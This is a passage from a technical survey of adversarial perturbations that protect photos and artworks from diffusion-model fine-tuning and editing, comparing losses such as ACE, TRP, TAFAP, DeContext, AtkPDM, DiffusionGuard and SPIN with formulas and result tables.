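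They chose a target that people would find ugly, because making an image improbable under the model, as AdvDM aims to do, need not make the output look bad. They started from Mist's repeated pattern and tuned it. Raising the contrast increased the damage, while repeating the pattern more densely helped only up to a point. A photograph of a face and a painting also worked as targets, but less well. The targeted ASPL loss failed with all three targets, so the form of the loss matters as well as the target.

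ACE has two variants that test its design. ACE+ adds an encoder term, 100 · ‖z₀ − 𝒯‖², to the loss. ACE\* keeps the original loss but uses a conference logo, repeated on a black background, as its target. Like ASPL, ACE and both variants alternate between fine-tuning a surrogate model and updating the images. Fine-tuning took only 1.5 per cent of the running time for a set of 20 images.

Zheng and colleagues used a budget of only 4/255 and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA on 20 pictures at a time. CLIP-IQA in the table measures how well a generated picture fits a description such as "a bad photo of a person", so higher values mean stronger protection.

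| Loss | Faces, CLIP-IQA | Faces, FDFR | Faces, ISM | Paintings, CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 20.7 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 22.9 |
| AdvDM | 24.5 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 34.0 |
| ASPL | 33.6 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 46.7 |
| ACE | 31.5 | 1.00 | – | 40.5 |
| ACE+ | 35.7 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 48.5 |
| ACE\* | 32.8 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 76.5 |

With ACE, the detector found no face in any generated picture, so there was no ISM to report. The result is striking at such a small budget, but it seems fragile. Adding the encoder term lowered FDFR to 0.07, and ASPL scored better than ACE on CLIP-IQA for both faces and paintings. The face pictures came from only five people. Zheng and colleagues also shortened ASPL to four rounds to save time, which may have weakened it.

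Others have measured much lower failure rates at three times the budget. Park and colleagues found an FDFR of 0.14 for ACE at 12/255. Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory*, found 0.02 at 12.75/255, using only ACE's targeted loss. Both used fewer pictures per person, 4 and about 12 respectively. Zheng and colleagues also report training for 1,000 epochs, while Park and colleagues report 300 steps. A model that trains longer on more pictures with the same error may learn that error more thoroughly.

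Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 artists, who saw one output produced under ACE and one under ASPL and picked the worse. They picked ACE's in 55.48 per cent of the 1,451 valid votes counted in the appendix. If the votes were independent, the standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points, so the preference is probably real, but it is much smaller than one would expect from the gap in FDFR.

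### What the model learns from a shared error

Zheng and colleagues hypothesize that ACE's perturbation makes the original model mispredict the noise on the protected pictures, and that fine-tuning reduces the loss by teaching the model a bias that reverses this error. When the model later generates new pictures, the error is absent but the bias remains, so the reversed pattern appears in the output. In slides on the same work, they add that the wrong direction compounds over the denoising steps.

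In the simplest case, fine-tuning learns only a constant bias, and the bias that minimises the squared error is minus the average error over all the pictures. If n errors have the same length but unrelated directions, their average is about 1/√n as long as a single error, which is half as long for four pictures and 22 per cent as long for 20. If the errors are identical, their average is as long as a single error. A real network can also learn a different correction for each picture, so errors in unrelated directions may still do some damage.

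To test the hypothesis, Zheng and colleagues compared the original model's error on protected pictures with the fine-tuned model's error on clean ones. Under ACE, the two errors had a cosine similarity of −0.3044, so they point in partly opposite directions. Two random vectors with 16,384 independent entries would typically have a cosine of about ±0.01. Neighbouring entries in a latent are related, so larger values are more likely by chance, but −0.30 is still hard to attribute to chance alone. However, a cosine of −0.30 means that the reverse of the original model's error accounts for only 9 per cent of the squared length of the fine-tuned model's error. The measurement therefore supports a partial reversal under ACE, but doesn't establish that the reversal causes most of the damage. For ASPL, Zheng and colleagues show the errors as images and give no cosine.

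Peng and colleagues reached a different but closely related conclusion, that protection works because the encoder distorts the latents, which the denoiser then learns without difficulty. Since the residual is proportional to z₀ − ẑ₀, cancelling it on a protected picture means moving the denoiser's estimate ẑ₀ to the distorted latent. A model that has learned to reverse the error has therefore also learned the distortion, and if all the pictures share a distortion, the model is more likely to add it to new ones.

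Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models*, emphasise the prompt instead, especially DreamBooth's rare identifier, such as "sks". They passed protected portraits through CLIP, a network that maps pictures and text into a common space, and found that the portraits had moved away from the region for "person". A classifier based on CLIP was also more likely to label them as noise. Liu and colleagues argue that the model then associates the identifier with the noise pattern, because the pattern is easier to learn than the face. To counter the protection, they add another word to the training prompts so that the model associates the pattern with that word. In their examples, the identifier then produces clean portraits.

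This shortcut would form during the stranger's own training, whatever identifier they use. That fits a test in which Le and colleagues computed perturbations for "sks" and then fine-tuned with "t@t". ISM stayed low at 0.30, although FDFR fell from 0.63 to 0.34.

Liu and colleagues also note that the generated portraits look worse than the protected training pictures. They take this as a sign that the model learns an abstract concept of noise as well as the visible pattern. But the model trains on latents, and a distorted latent can decode to a much worse picture than the protected one. A better test would compare the output with the decoded latents. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the output matched the decoded latent, but the model had memorised a single picture, so it could not have learned a pattern shared by several.

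### Steering part of the training run

If the damage comes from what the model learns, the owner could also try to control the weight updates. Lee and colleagues criticise Mist and ASPL for computing perturbations against snapshots of the weights, because later training can dilute the perturbations' effect. Their method, TAFAP, borrows from dataset distillation, which constructs a small data set that trains a model along the same path as a large one.

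They first fine-tune a model on pictures of another person, the target, and save the weights after each step. Then they pick a saved point W_i, train from there for k steps on the protected pictures to reach W′_{i+k}, and adjust the perturbation to lower

‖W′_{i+k} − W_{i+k}‖² / ‖W_{i+k} − W_i‖²

The loss is 0 if the protected pictures change the weights exactly as the target's pictures did, and 1 if they leave the weights where they were. With k = 8, the computation fits on a 24 GB GPU because only the small LoRA matrices change. TAFAP solves the two-level problem properly, but only over short stretches of training drawn from the first 600 steps. Lee and colleagues multiply the loss by 100 to stop very small gradients from rounding to zero. PGD uses only the signs of the gradients, so the factor doesn't otherwise affect the perturbation.

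Their tests used 256 × 256 pictures, a budget of 12.75/255 and only the targeted parts of the competing losses. The similarity scores in the table compare faces, as in ISM.

| Loss | Similarity to protected person | Similarity to target person | FDFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.536 | 0.042 | 0.000 |
| Mist | 0.368 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Targeted ASPL | 0.226 | 0.147 | 0.134 |
| ACE | 0.405 | 0.177 | 0.019 |
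| TAFAP | 0.202 | 0.393 | 0.000 |

TAFAP hid the protected person only slightly better than targeted ASPL did. ASPL distorted the faces, whereas TAFAP led the model to generate well-formed faces that resembled the target, so an FDFR of 0 doesn't indicate failure here. The good result for targeted ASPL contradicts Le and colleagues' own finding, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

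### The target residual projection loss

Park and colleagues instead keep the surrogate frozen at its original weights. They start from the gradient that fine-tuning uses, 2 · J_Wᵀ · r_p, where r_p is the residual of the protected image and J_W contains the derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to the weights. J_W depends on whether the stranger trains the whole model or only LoRA matrices, but at the original weights r_p is the same in both cases. The owner can therefore influence the first training steps through r_p without knowing which method the stranger will use. How much of that influence lasts as the weights change has to be tested experimentally.

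Following Zheng and colleagues' hypothesis, they want the residuals of all protected pictures to share a direction. For this direction they use the residual r_t of a target image, averaged over 20 timesteps with five draws of noise at each. Pulling r_p towards r_t with squared error, which they call exact matching, gives

‖r_p − r_t‖² = ‖r_p‖² − 2⟨r_p, r_t⟩ + ‖r_t‖²

The first term is the squared magnitude of the protected image's residual, the second rewards alignment with the target, and the last is a constant. Minimising the whole expression increases the alignment but also favours a smaller ‖r_p‖². The fine-tuner minimises this same magnitude term, so exact matching pushes the fine-tuner's loss down before fine-tuning begins.

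For example, if r_p = (1, 3) and r_t = (2, 0), the three terms are 10, −4 and 4, which add up to 10. Exact matching moves the residual along r_t − r_p = (1, −3). Halfway, the residual is (1.5, 1.5). Its component along the target has grown from 1 to 1.5, but its squared length, which is the training loss, has fallen from 10 to 4.5. When the residual reaches r_t, the training loss is 4.

Park and colleagues therefore keep only the alignment term, divided by the length of the target residual. This is the target residual projection (TRP) loss:

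minimise −⟨r_p, r_t⟩/‖r_t‖ over δ

with an average over timesteps and draws of noise. In the example, the projection of r_p onto the target direction is 2/2 = 1. A step of the same length as before, about 1.58, now leads to (2.58, 3). The projection rises to 2.58 and the training loss to 15.7. The loss also has no point at which the residual is long enough. Exact matching would rate a residual of (5, 3) worse than the original (1, 3), with a squared distance of 18 instead of 10, whereas the projection rises from 1 to 5.

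The projection is also the limit of exact matching as the target grows. If the target is c · r_t, exact matching pulls the residual along c · r_t − r_p. For c = 10, this is (19, −3), which is already close to the target direction.

ACE fits the same scheme. The prediction equals r_p + ε, so ACE's squared error is ‖r_p − (𝒯 − ε)‖², with 𝒯 − ε as the reference instead of r_t. The noise averages out over many draws, leaving the latent 𝒯 as the shared direction.

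### Separating the direction from the size

ACE and TRP use different references and compare the residual with them in different ways. Park and colleagues tested the combinations in one PGD loop on ten people and ten artists, with a budget of 12/255 and without fine-tuning the surrogate. The style score measures similarity to the artist's own paintings. Lower face and style scores mean better protection.

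| Loss | Reference | Residual length | Face score | Style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 40.5 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Untargeted, raising the training loss | – | 57.4 | 0.346 | 0.383 |
| ACE, squared error | 𝒯 − ε | 48.5 | 0.255 | 0.311 |
| Projection with ACE's reference | 𝒯 − ε | 51.4 | 0.247 | 0.307 |
| Exact matching | r_t | 33.2 | 0.360 | 0.315 |
| TRP | r_t | 52.1 | 0.069 | 0.157 |

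The untargeted loss produced the longest residual but gave little protection, so a large residual alone is not enough. A fixed direction alone is not enough either. Exact matching with r_t barely improved the face score because the residual shrank below its original length. The projection with ACE's reference had both a fixed direction and a residual nearly as long as TRP's, but it protected no better than ordinary ACE, so the choice of direction also matters.

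The residual's direction after fine-tuning supports this reading. On the protected faces, the fine-tuned model's residual had a cosine with r_t of 0.37 under TRP and 0.39 under exact matching, but 0 under the untargeted loss. Both losses that use r_t therefore left an error in the intended direction after 300 steps of LoRA training. Of these two, only TRP also produced a long residual before training. The cosine for ACE was 0.13, but this is less informative because it compares ACE's residual with TRP's target instead of 𝒯. These cosines don't directly test the hypothesis of a reversed bias, which would require measuring the fine-tuned model's error on clean images.

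It is less clear why the target's residual should be a better direction than its latent. Park and colleagues note that r_t lies in the same space as r_p. Apart from a weight for each timestep, r_t is the average difference between the target's latent and the denoiser's estimate of it, so it contains what the denoiser tends to miss, while the latent 𝒯 also contains what the denoiser predicts well. A more specific reason may therefore be that a small perturbation can enlarge the kind of error the denoiser already makes more easily than it can impose an arbitrary pattern.

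ACE's squared error contains the same magnitude term as exact matching, but under ACE the residual grew from 40.5 to 48.5, which seems to contradict the algebra. The noise in ACE's reference is probably the reason. ACE pulls the whole prediction towards 𝒯 and away from ε, which tends to make the prediction shorter. A denoiser trained with squared error predicts a shorter vector when it is less certain, and its residual is then longer. So ACE doesn't help the fine-tuner the way exact matching does, and replacing its squared error with a projection hardly changes the result.

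The two ways of using r_t also respond differently to the budget:

| Budget | Face score, exact matching | Face score, TRP | Style score, exact matching | Style score, TRP | Residual length, exact matching | Residual length, TRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.434 | 0.405 | 0.397 | 0.428 | 38.6 | 43.0 |
| 4/255 | 0.464 | 0.338 | 0.393 | 0.398 | 36.9 | 46.0 |
| 8/255 | 0.457 | 0.134 | 0.359 | 0.248 | 34.5 | 49.8 |
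| 12/255 | 0.360 | 0.069 | 0.315 | 0.157 | 33.2 | 52.1 |
| 16/255 | 0.316 | 0.035 | 0.273 | 0.133 | 32.5 | 53.7 |

Under exact matching, a larger budget shortens the residual, and even at 16/255 the face score is 0.316. Every increase in TRP's budget lengthens the residual and improves both scores. However, TRP has no useful effect at 2/255 and only a modest one at 4/255. Zheng and colleagues reported that ACE removed every detectable face at 4/255. Most of TRP's improvement in the face score comes between 4/255 and 8/255.

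The comparison is unusually well controlled, and the gap between 0.069 and 0.247 is large for this field, even with only ten people. The main weakness is that Park and colleagues used a single target image throughout. Liang and Wu found large differences between targets for Mist, so another image might narrow or widen the gap. The result also weakens the case for alternating with a surrogate. In Park and colleagues' tests on the same ten people, the official version of ACE, which includes fine-tuning steps, reached 0.224, a little better than 0.255 without them. TRP, which kept the weights fixed, did far better than either.

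### A generator in place of the optimisation

Minimising the TRP loss for one picture took 100 PGD steps and 10.4 seconds. Park and colleagues also trained a small diffusion model, called PDM, to produce the perturbation directly. Given the clean picture and r_t, PDM denoises random noise into a perturbation in 50 steps. This takes 1.04 seconds and needs no gradients.

PDM first learns to imitate 10,000 perturbations found by PGD, half for faces and half for artworks, with varying step sizes and numbers of steps. It then trains on the TRP loss directly. PDM generates a perturbation, the program adds it to the picture, and the gradient of the loss updates PDM's weights. Backpropagating through all 50 denoising steps would take too much memory, so each update uses two steps drawn at random from the later part of the run. The program also compresses, resizes or adds noise to most of the pictures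 before computing the loss, so that PDM learns perturbations that survive these changes.

PDM needed both training stages to outperform PGD. The ISM of the fine-tuned models was 0.171 with imitation alone, 0.175 with the TRP loss alone, and 0.118 with both, compared with 0.128 for PGD. Training took about 34 GPU-hours in total. PDM saves 9.4 seconds per picture, so it has to protect about 13,000 pictures before it reduces overall computation. It therefore makes most sense as a shared service or a download.

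Park and colleagues also tried adding one fixed perturbation to every picture, which would take no time. This gave an ISM of 0.222, much worse than PDM's 0.118. Giving every picture the same error therefore requires a different perturbation for each one, because the encoder and the denoiser respond differently to the same change depending on the picture's content.

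## Losses on attention, early steps and the predicted edit

A loss on the latent or on a single noise prediction measures damage partway through an edit. According to *SPIN*, later denoising steps may weaken that damage before it reaches the finished picture. The damage may also miss what the edit depends on. *AdvPaint* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which an inpainting model was asked to draw an orange in a photograph protected with AdvDM. The background came out noisy, but the orange was unaffected.

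Newer losses therefore act where the source picture enters the edit, which differs between editors, or on an estimate of the finished result.

### Attention in inpainting models

An attention layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v at each position of its input. It compares each query with all the keys and turns the scores into weights:

A = softmax(qkᵀ/√d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The weights for each query add up to 1, and the position receives the average of the values under those weights. In self-attention, q, k and v all come from the picture. In cross-attention, k and v come from the prompt, so a perturbation can change only q.

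Jeon and colleagues push every vector that a perturbation can reach away from its original value:

maximise Σ_l ( ‖Δq_cross‖² + ‖Δq_self‖² + ‖Δk_self‖² + ‖Δv_self‖² ) over δ

Each Δ is the difference between the protected and the original image in layer l. PGD uses only the first denoising step. To allow for different masks, the method computes one perturbation for an enlarged box around the main object and another for everything outside it.

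They also ran the older losses against the same inpainting model, so the surrogate cannot explain the difference. The table gives the FID between the inpainted and source pictures for 100 images. A higher FID means more disruption.

| Loss | FID, object replaced | FID, background replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder loss | 211 | 146 |
| Lowering the training loss | 182 | 107 |
| Raising the training loss | 225 | 142 |
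| Attention loss, one perturbation | 346 | 266 |
| Attention loss, two perturbations | 348 | 304 |

A single perturbation made with this loss already did far better than those made with the older losses, so most of the gain comes from the loss. This is probably because self-attention carries information from the kept region into the region being repainted. The training loss averages the error over the whole latent, so PGD can raise it by increasing the error in the kept region alone.

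FID against the source pictures is a weak measure of failure because a successful replacement also changes the picture, and the comparison leaves out unprotected images. The examples are more convincing. The model drew nothing in the masked area when prompted for a pineapple. When prompted to put a bear at a waterfall, it drew a second bear even though the kept region already contained one.

### Attention maps and fine-tuning

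Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Diffusion*, apply a loss to the attention weights themselves (they are not the group behind ACE). Their semantic disturbance loss is

minimise E‖M − M_target‖² over δ

where M is the cross-attention map between the picture and the prompt, and M_target is a map of zeros. If M contains the weights after the softmax, it can't reach zero, because each row adds up to 1. For two words with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum of squares is 0.82, and for 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.5, the lowest possible value. The loss therefore pulls each position towards attending equally to every word, so that the map no longer shows which part of the picture a word refers to. CoPSAM, another method, compares attention maps by cosine similarity.

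Anti-Diffusion adds this term to AdvDM's loss and alternates between updating the perturbation and fine-tuning a surrogate model, much as Anti-DreamBooth does. It also learns a text embedding for each image, starting from an empty prompt, because the image's owner can't know what prompt someone else will use.

On VGGFace2 with DreamBooth, ISM was 0.66 without protection, 0.24 with Anti-DreamBooth and 0.15 with Anti-Diffusion. FDFR was almost the same for the two defences, at 0.60 and 0.62. A different test prompt reduced Anti-DreamBooth's FDFR to 0.37 but Anti-Diffusion's only to 0.60, so the learned embedding may account for much of the advantage. With LoRA, the ISM gap nearly disappeared, at 0.37 for Anti-DreamBooth and 0.35 for Anti-Diffusion. The two defences differ in both embedding and loss, so these comparisons don't show how much the attention term contributes.

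### Cutting off the source picture in diffusion transformers

FLUX Kontext and similar editors use a transformer as the denoiser. The transformer splits the prompt, the noisy latent of the new picture and the latent of the source picture into tokens and joins them into one sequence, so the source picture can influence the new one only through attention between tokens.

*DeContext as Defense* first tested whether the training loss still works in this setting. Its version of Diff-PGD, the velocity counterpart of AdvDM, is

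maximise E‖v_θ(z_t, t, x + δ, c) − (n − z\*)‖² over δ, where z_t = (1 − σ_t)z\* + σ_t n

Here c is the prompt and z\* is the latent of the picture the editor should produce. Unlike AdvDM's noisy latent, z_t contains no perturbation, and δ enters only through the source picture.

The paper's pseudocode uses z_t − z\* as the correct velocity instead of n − z\*. Since z_t − z\* = σ_t(n − z\*), the two are nearly equal at the noisiest steps, where σ_t is close to 1. At later steps, σ_t is smaller, so the target is too short and PGD could raise the loss just by lengthening a correct prediction. If the experiments used this formula, the baseline was weaker than it needed to be at those steps.

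Diff-PGD made the output look much worse but left the person recognisable. On VGGFace2, BRISQUE rose from 15.8 to 74.2, while ISM fell only from 0.78 to 0.60. The researchers then manually removed the attention from the new picture's queries to the source picture's keys, and the editor generated a picture from the prompt alone. Removing the attention directly tests the mechanism without any perturbation, so the result is good evidence that attention is the right place to intervene.

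DeContext's loss reproduces this effect through the pixels. For each query from the new picture, it adds up the weights on all keys from the source picture. It averages these sums over queries, attention heads and layers to get the context proportion r_ctx, and then solves

maximise 1 − r_ctx over δ

The weights add up to 1, so any attention the source picture loses goes to the prompt and the new picture's tokens. Unlike Anti-Diffusion's map, r_ctx can therefore approach zero.

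The method concentrates on the timesteps and blocks where the source picture has the most influence. Gradients with respect to the source picture were largest at the noisiest steps, so PGD draws t from 980 to 1,000. The noisy latent at these steps is almost pure noise, so random noise can replace it and the owner needs no example of a finished edit. The model has 19 "double" blocks followed by 38 "single" ones. Attacking the first 25 single blocks gave an ISM of 0.13, compared with 0.20 for the last 25 and 0.52 for all the double blocks.

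After 800 PGD steps, each using a prompt drawn from a pool of 60, ISM fell to 0.16 on VGGFace2 and from 0.79 to 0.12 on CelebA-HQ. The detector still found a face in every output, so the editor produced a believable picture of somebody else. The perturbation budget was 0.1, which is fairly large whether pixel values run from −1 to 1 (13 levels) or from 0 to 1 (26 levels).

DeContext has little effect when the editor hardly uses the source picture. When a prompt turned the picture into a mountain hiking scene with a new pose, DeContext changed only small details, such as the person's size.

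### Features inside models without an encoder

Pixel-space models are harder to disrupt with losses on the denoiser, because they have no encoder to magnify the perturbation. Xue and Chen found that they resist the training loss. *Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2024) disrupted several of them with AtkPDM. This method adds noise to the clean and the protected image, passes both through the denoiser, and compares the features in its middle block, where a U-Net's representation is most compressed.

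The distance is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. The method treats the features as Gaussian, with means μ and μ′ and covariances Σ and Σ′, so the squared distance is

‖μ − μ′‖² + trace(Σ + Σ′ − 2(Σ′^½ Σ Σ′^½)^½)

For a single feature with standard deviations s and s′, this reduces to (μ − μ′)² + (s − s′)². The loss therefore rewards a change in either the average or the spread of the features.

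AtkPDM limits how visible the perturbation is with a second loss instead of an ℓ∞ budget. This fidelity loss uses the same kind of distance as the feature loss, but computes it on features from an image classifier. After each step that raises the feature loss, the algorithm adjusts the image until the fidelity loss is back below its limit.

AtkPDM+ is a variant designed to make the perturbed image look more natural. It encodes the image with Stable Diffusion's encoder, changes only the latent, and decodes the result. The pixel-space model under attack has no such encoder, so the encoder and decoder serve only to shape the perturbation. Because the decoder was trained to produce ordinary images, it tends to turn changes in the latent into plausible detail instead of pixel noise.

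Shih and colleagues tested three small pixel-space models with 30 images each, using SDEdit without a prompt. In the table, "image" is the LPIPS between the protected and original images (lower is better), and "edit" is the LPIPS between the edited versions of those images (higher is better).

| Method | Churches, image | Churches, edit | Cats, image | Cats, edit | Faces, image | Faces, edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
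| AdvDM | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| SDS(−) | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| AtkPDM | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| AtkPDM+ | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

AdvDM left the edits of faces almost unchanged even though its perturbation was very visible. AtkPDM disrupted all three models with much smaller visible changes. AtkPDM+, which works in the latent space, made the perturbation even less visible but also less disruptive, and on cats it was no more disruptive than SDS(−).

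The ablation on churches compares two losses at the same visibility, with the fidelity loss in place and protected images at an LPIPS of 0.13. Edits had an LPIPS of 0.08 when the method raised the training loss and 0.33 when it raised the feature distance. The denoiser's resistance to the training loss therefore does not extend to every loss, although this evidence comes from small models that each generate one kind of picture. On DeepFloyd IF, a larger model that follows text, AtkPDM+ reached an edit LPIPS of only 0.10. SDS(−) reached 0.36 there, but its protected images had an LPIPS of 0.46, compared with 0.06 for AtkPDM+.

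### Differentiating through the whole edit

The most direct loss compares the finished edit with a target. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack does this, and Choi and colleagues write it as

minimise E‖x̂(x + δ; ε, y, M) − x_target‖² over δ

where x̂ is the complete edit made from starting noise ε, prompt y and mask M. The target can be a plain grey image. Later denoising can't undo the damage without the loss registering it, because the loss covers every step.

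Computing the gradient is slow because a single PGD update for a 50-step edit requires 50 forward and 50 backward passes through the denoiser. On Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), *SPIN* measured 311 seconds per image for this attack, compared with 8.4 seconds for PhotoGuard's encoder loss.

The full attack's extra computation improved protection only when the editor used the same instruction as the optimisation. In that case, the LPIPS distance between the edits of protected and clean images was 0.395 with the full attack and 0.325 with the encoder loss. On five instructions that the optimisation had not used, the distances were 0.299 and 0.301. On InstructPix2Pix, the new instructions raised the full attack's PSNR from 13.2 to 16.8 dB, but the encoder loss's only from 13.9 to 14.4 dB. The full attack apparently follows one edit so closely that it fits the perturbation to that edit.

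### The first denoising step

DiffusionGuard, Choi and colleagues' method, looks only at the start of the run. An ordinary diffusion model produces a rough outline first and adds detail later. They found that an inpainting model already produces fine detail, such as a face, at the first step. Its training rewards copying the kept region, and it receives that region in full from the beginning. The loss is

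maximise ‖ε_θ(z_T; y, T, M, x + δ)‖² over δ

where z_T is pure noise. This raises the length of the first predicted noise vector and needs only one pass through the denoiser in each direction.

Li and colleagues' argument that a longer prediction can help to cancel a perturbation doesn't apply here, because z_T contains no perturbation to cancel.

An error at the first step can strongly affect the result. Under the DDIM formula with Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the first noise prediction in a 50-step run has about 12 times the weight of the last in the rescaled latent. Later predictions can still correct part of the error, because each one is computed from the current latent.

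Choi and colleagues compared their early-step loss with the training loss and with PhotoGuard's loss on the finished image, using the same mask and model. Their loss did best on most measures. In a separate comparison, it reached about the same PSNR in 11 seconds as PhotoGuard did in 90. To handle masks that the owner can't foresee, the full method also shrinks the outline of its training mask by random amounts during optimisation.

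The benchmark had 42 images, each with five masks and ten prompts. On the four masks per image not used in the optimisation, AdvDM changed the edits almost as much as DiffusionGuard did, with a PSNR against the clean edits of 13.4 dB compared with 13.2. But AdvDM did not stop the edits from following the prompt. A score for how well the change in the picture matches the prompt was 24.3 both with AdvDM and without protection, and 21.8 with DiffusionGuard. DiffusionGuard's advantage on this score was modest for these masks and larger for the mask used in the optimisation, where the score fell from 24.4 to 19.0.

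### The inversion path

Inversion-based editors run DDIM backwards from the latent z₀ to a noise pattern z_T, and depend on an accurate z_T. AdvDM adds random noise to the latent, which these editors never do. Hong and colleagues therefore compute their losses along the path the editor follows.

Their first loss, DIA-PT, raises the distance between the two ends of the path:

maximise ‖z_T − z₀‖² over δ

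By the inversion formula, z_T is √ᾱ_T · z₀ plus a weighted sum of the noise predictions from every step. Subtracting z₀ gives the total change from inversion. The second loss, DIA-R, is computed by inverting the protected image to z_T and then reconstructing it, and the attack increases the distance between the reconstruction and the protected image. This loss is closer to what the editor needs, because an inaccurate reconstruction also spoils the parts of the image that the edit should leave unchanged.

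The gradients of both losses pass through many denoising steps, but they can be computed exactly with the memory needed for a single step. The program first runs the whole path and keeps only the latent at each step. It then works backwards, rerunning one step at a time with gradient tracking on, multiplying the incoming gradient by that step's Jacobian, and discarding the intermediate results. This extends Li and colleagues' two-stage gradient to the whole path, though it still takes the time to compute every step.

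Hong and colleagues measured the CLIP similarity between each edit and its prompt for nine combinations of inversion and editing methods. Lower similarity means stronger protection. DIA-R did best on five combinations and DIA-PT on one. With negative-prompt inversion followed by Prompt-to-Prompt editing, for example, similarity was 25.5 without protection, 19.0 with AdvDM and 15.1 with DIA-R. On plain DDIM editing, PID, a loss on the encoder, did better than both DIA losses, with a similarity of 21.2 against their 23.5.

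No method noticeably lowered the similarity for two of the nine combinations. Both used Prompt-to-Prompt, which copies attention maps from the reconstruction into the edit. The similarity measure may also have missed damage in these cases, since Hong and colleagues warn that a badly distorted picture can still match its prompt. Following the right path evidently helps, but an owner can't tell which path is right without knowing the editor.

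### Predicting the edit in one jump

*SPIN*, from October 2026, estimates the finished edit without running all the steps. It uses ẑ₀, the clean latent that the denoiser's prediction implies. For an editor that predicts noise, this is

ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ)/√ᾱ_t

and for one that predicts velocity, it is ẑ₀ = z_t − σ_t · v_θ. If the velocity is exactly n − z₀, the second formula gives (1 − σ_t)z₀ + σ_t n − σ_t(n − z₀) = z₀. In an SDEdit run, the first formula gives z₀ + δ_z − s_t · r, so a loss on ẑ₀ covers both the perturbation and the denoiser's error.

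The algorithm works as follows:

1. Edit the clean image once from start to finish with a chosen instruction, and keep the final latent z_ref as a fixed reference.
2. Draw four noise samples and keep them for the whole optimisation.
3. Encode the current protected image and run the editor to an early state, after the first denoising step.
4. From this state, take the next step four times, each time with one of the noise samples. This gives four neighbouring states, which stand for different ways in which the edit could continue.
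5. Run the denoiser on each neighbour and jump to its predicted clean latent.
6. Compute the cosine distance 1 − cos(ẑ₀, z_ref) for each, average the four, and take a PGD step that raises the average.

SPIN repeats steps 3 to 6 twenty times, with a step size of 1/255 and a budget of 8/255. Each update takes about six noise or velocity predictions, excluding any extra ones for guidance. PGD can start from δ = 0 because a one-step prediction differs from a full edit even for the clean image, so the initial distance is not zero.

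InstructPix2Pix uses a sampler that adds random noise at each step, and SPIN doubles that noise to spread the neighbours out. SD3's sampler is deterministic, so SPIN adds noise and adjusts the step to keep the distribution of the noisy latents the same, in theory.

An early state predicts the finished edit less accurately than a later one, but the neighbours differ more from one another and a change to the latent alters the result more. With heavy noise, the prediction is close to an average over possible pictures, so the loss mainly concerns layout and large structures. In the examples, SPIN changed the main subject or the scene, while many other methods added texture or shifted colours and left the requested edit in place.

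The tests used 500 images, each with the original instruction and five new ones. The success rate is the share of edits that failed to follow the instruction or were too degraded to use. Two AI models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL, judged each edit separately, and an edit counted as a success only if both found at least one of these faults. SIFM in the table is a 2025 method that disturbs features inside the editor. PSNR compares the edits of protected and clean images under the new instructions, and lower is better.

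| Method | Success on SD3, same / new instructions | Success on InstructPix2Pix, same / new | PSNR on SD3, new | PSNR on InstructPix2Pix, new | Seconds per image, SD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 58% / 67% | 83% / 82% | 19.8 | 14.4 | 8.4 |
| PhotoGuard, full | 66% / 64% | 83% / 81% | 20.2 | 16.8 | 311.0 |
| AdvDM | 84% / 68% | 85% / 82% | 14.4 | 16.7 | 14.9 |
| SIFM | 82% / 69% | 91% / 85% | 17.8 | 15.6 | 19.3 |
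| SPIN | 90% / 85% | 94% / 91% | 14.0 | 14.1 | 16.0 |

SPIN leads on every measure in the table except time, though it takes only about a twentieth as long as PhotoGuard's full attack. On SD3 with new instructions, its success rate is 16 points above the next best, but its PSNR is only 0.4 dB better than AdvDM's. On InstructPix2Pix, the PSNR for PhotoGuard's encoder loss is within 0.3 dB of SPIN's. The judges may have noticed failures that PSNR does not capture, such as a changed subject.

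The success rates are hard to interpret on their own, because some edits fail without any perturbation and the tables give no rates for unprotected images. The success rate of PhotoGuard's encoder loss on SD3 rose from 58 to 67 per cent with the new instructions, even though the edits became more similar to the clean ones. The new instructions were probably just harder for the editor. On InstructPix2Pix, the weakest method in the paper scored 77 per cent, so part of SPIN's 94 per cent may come from edits that would have failed anyway.

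In the ablation, the jump mattered more than the neighbours. On SD3 with the same instruction, PSNR was 20.8 dB with random noise, 11.7 dB with a jump from a single deterministic state, and 11.2 dB with four neighbours. With new instructions, going from one neighbour to four lowered PSNR from 14.6 to 14.0 dB on SD3 and from 15.5 to 14.1 dB on InstructPix2Pix. Eight neighbours took much longer and brought no consistent gain. All tests used noise that was not used in the optimisation, so four fixed samples are apparently enough to avoid fitting the perturbation to particular noise.

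*SPIN* does not compare cosine distance with squared error, so its results are not evidence that cosine distance is the better loss. The two losses could well give different results, since scaling the whole latent up or down would change the decoded image but not the cosine distance. The paper also measures the final latents by cosine distance, which is the quantity the method optimises, although the PSNR and LPIPS results are consistent with those measurements.

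### Editors that read the picture with a language model

Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit take in the source picture twice. An encoder turns it into a latent, as in other editors, and a vision-language model reads it together with the instruction. The hidden vectors of this model then tell the denoiser what to change. *DiE-VL*, from November 2026, attacks only the vision-language model:

minimise Σ_l α_l · ( 0.4 · cos_image,l + 0.6 · cos_instruction,l ) over δ

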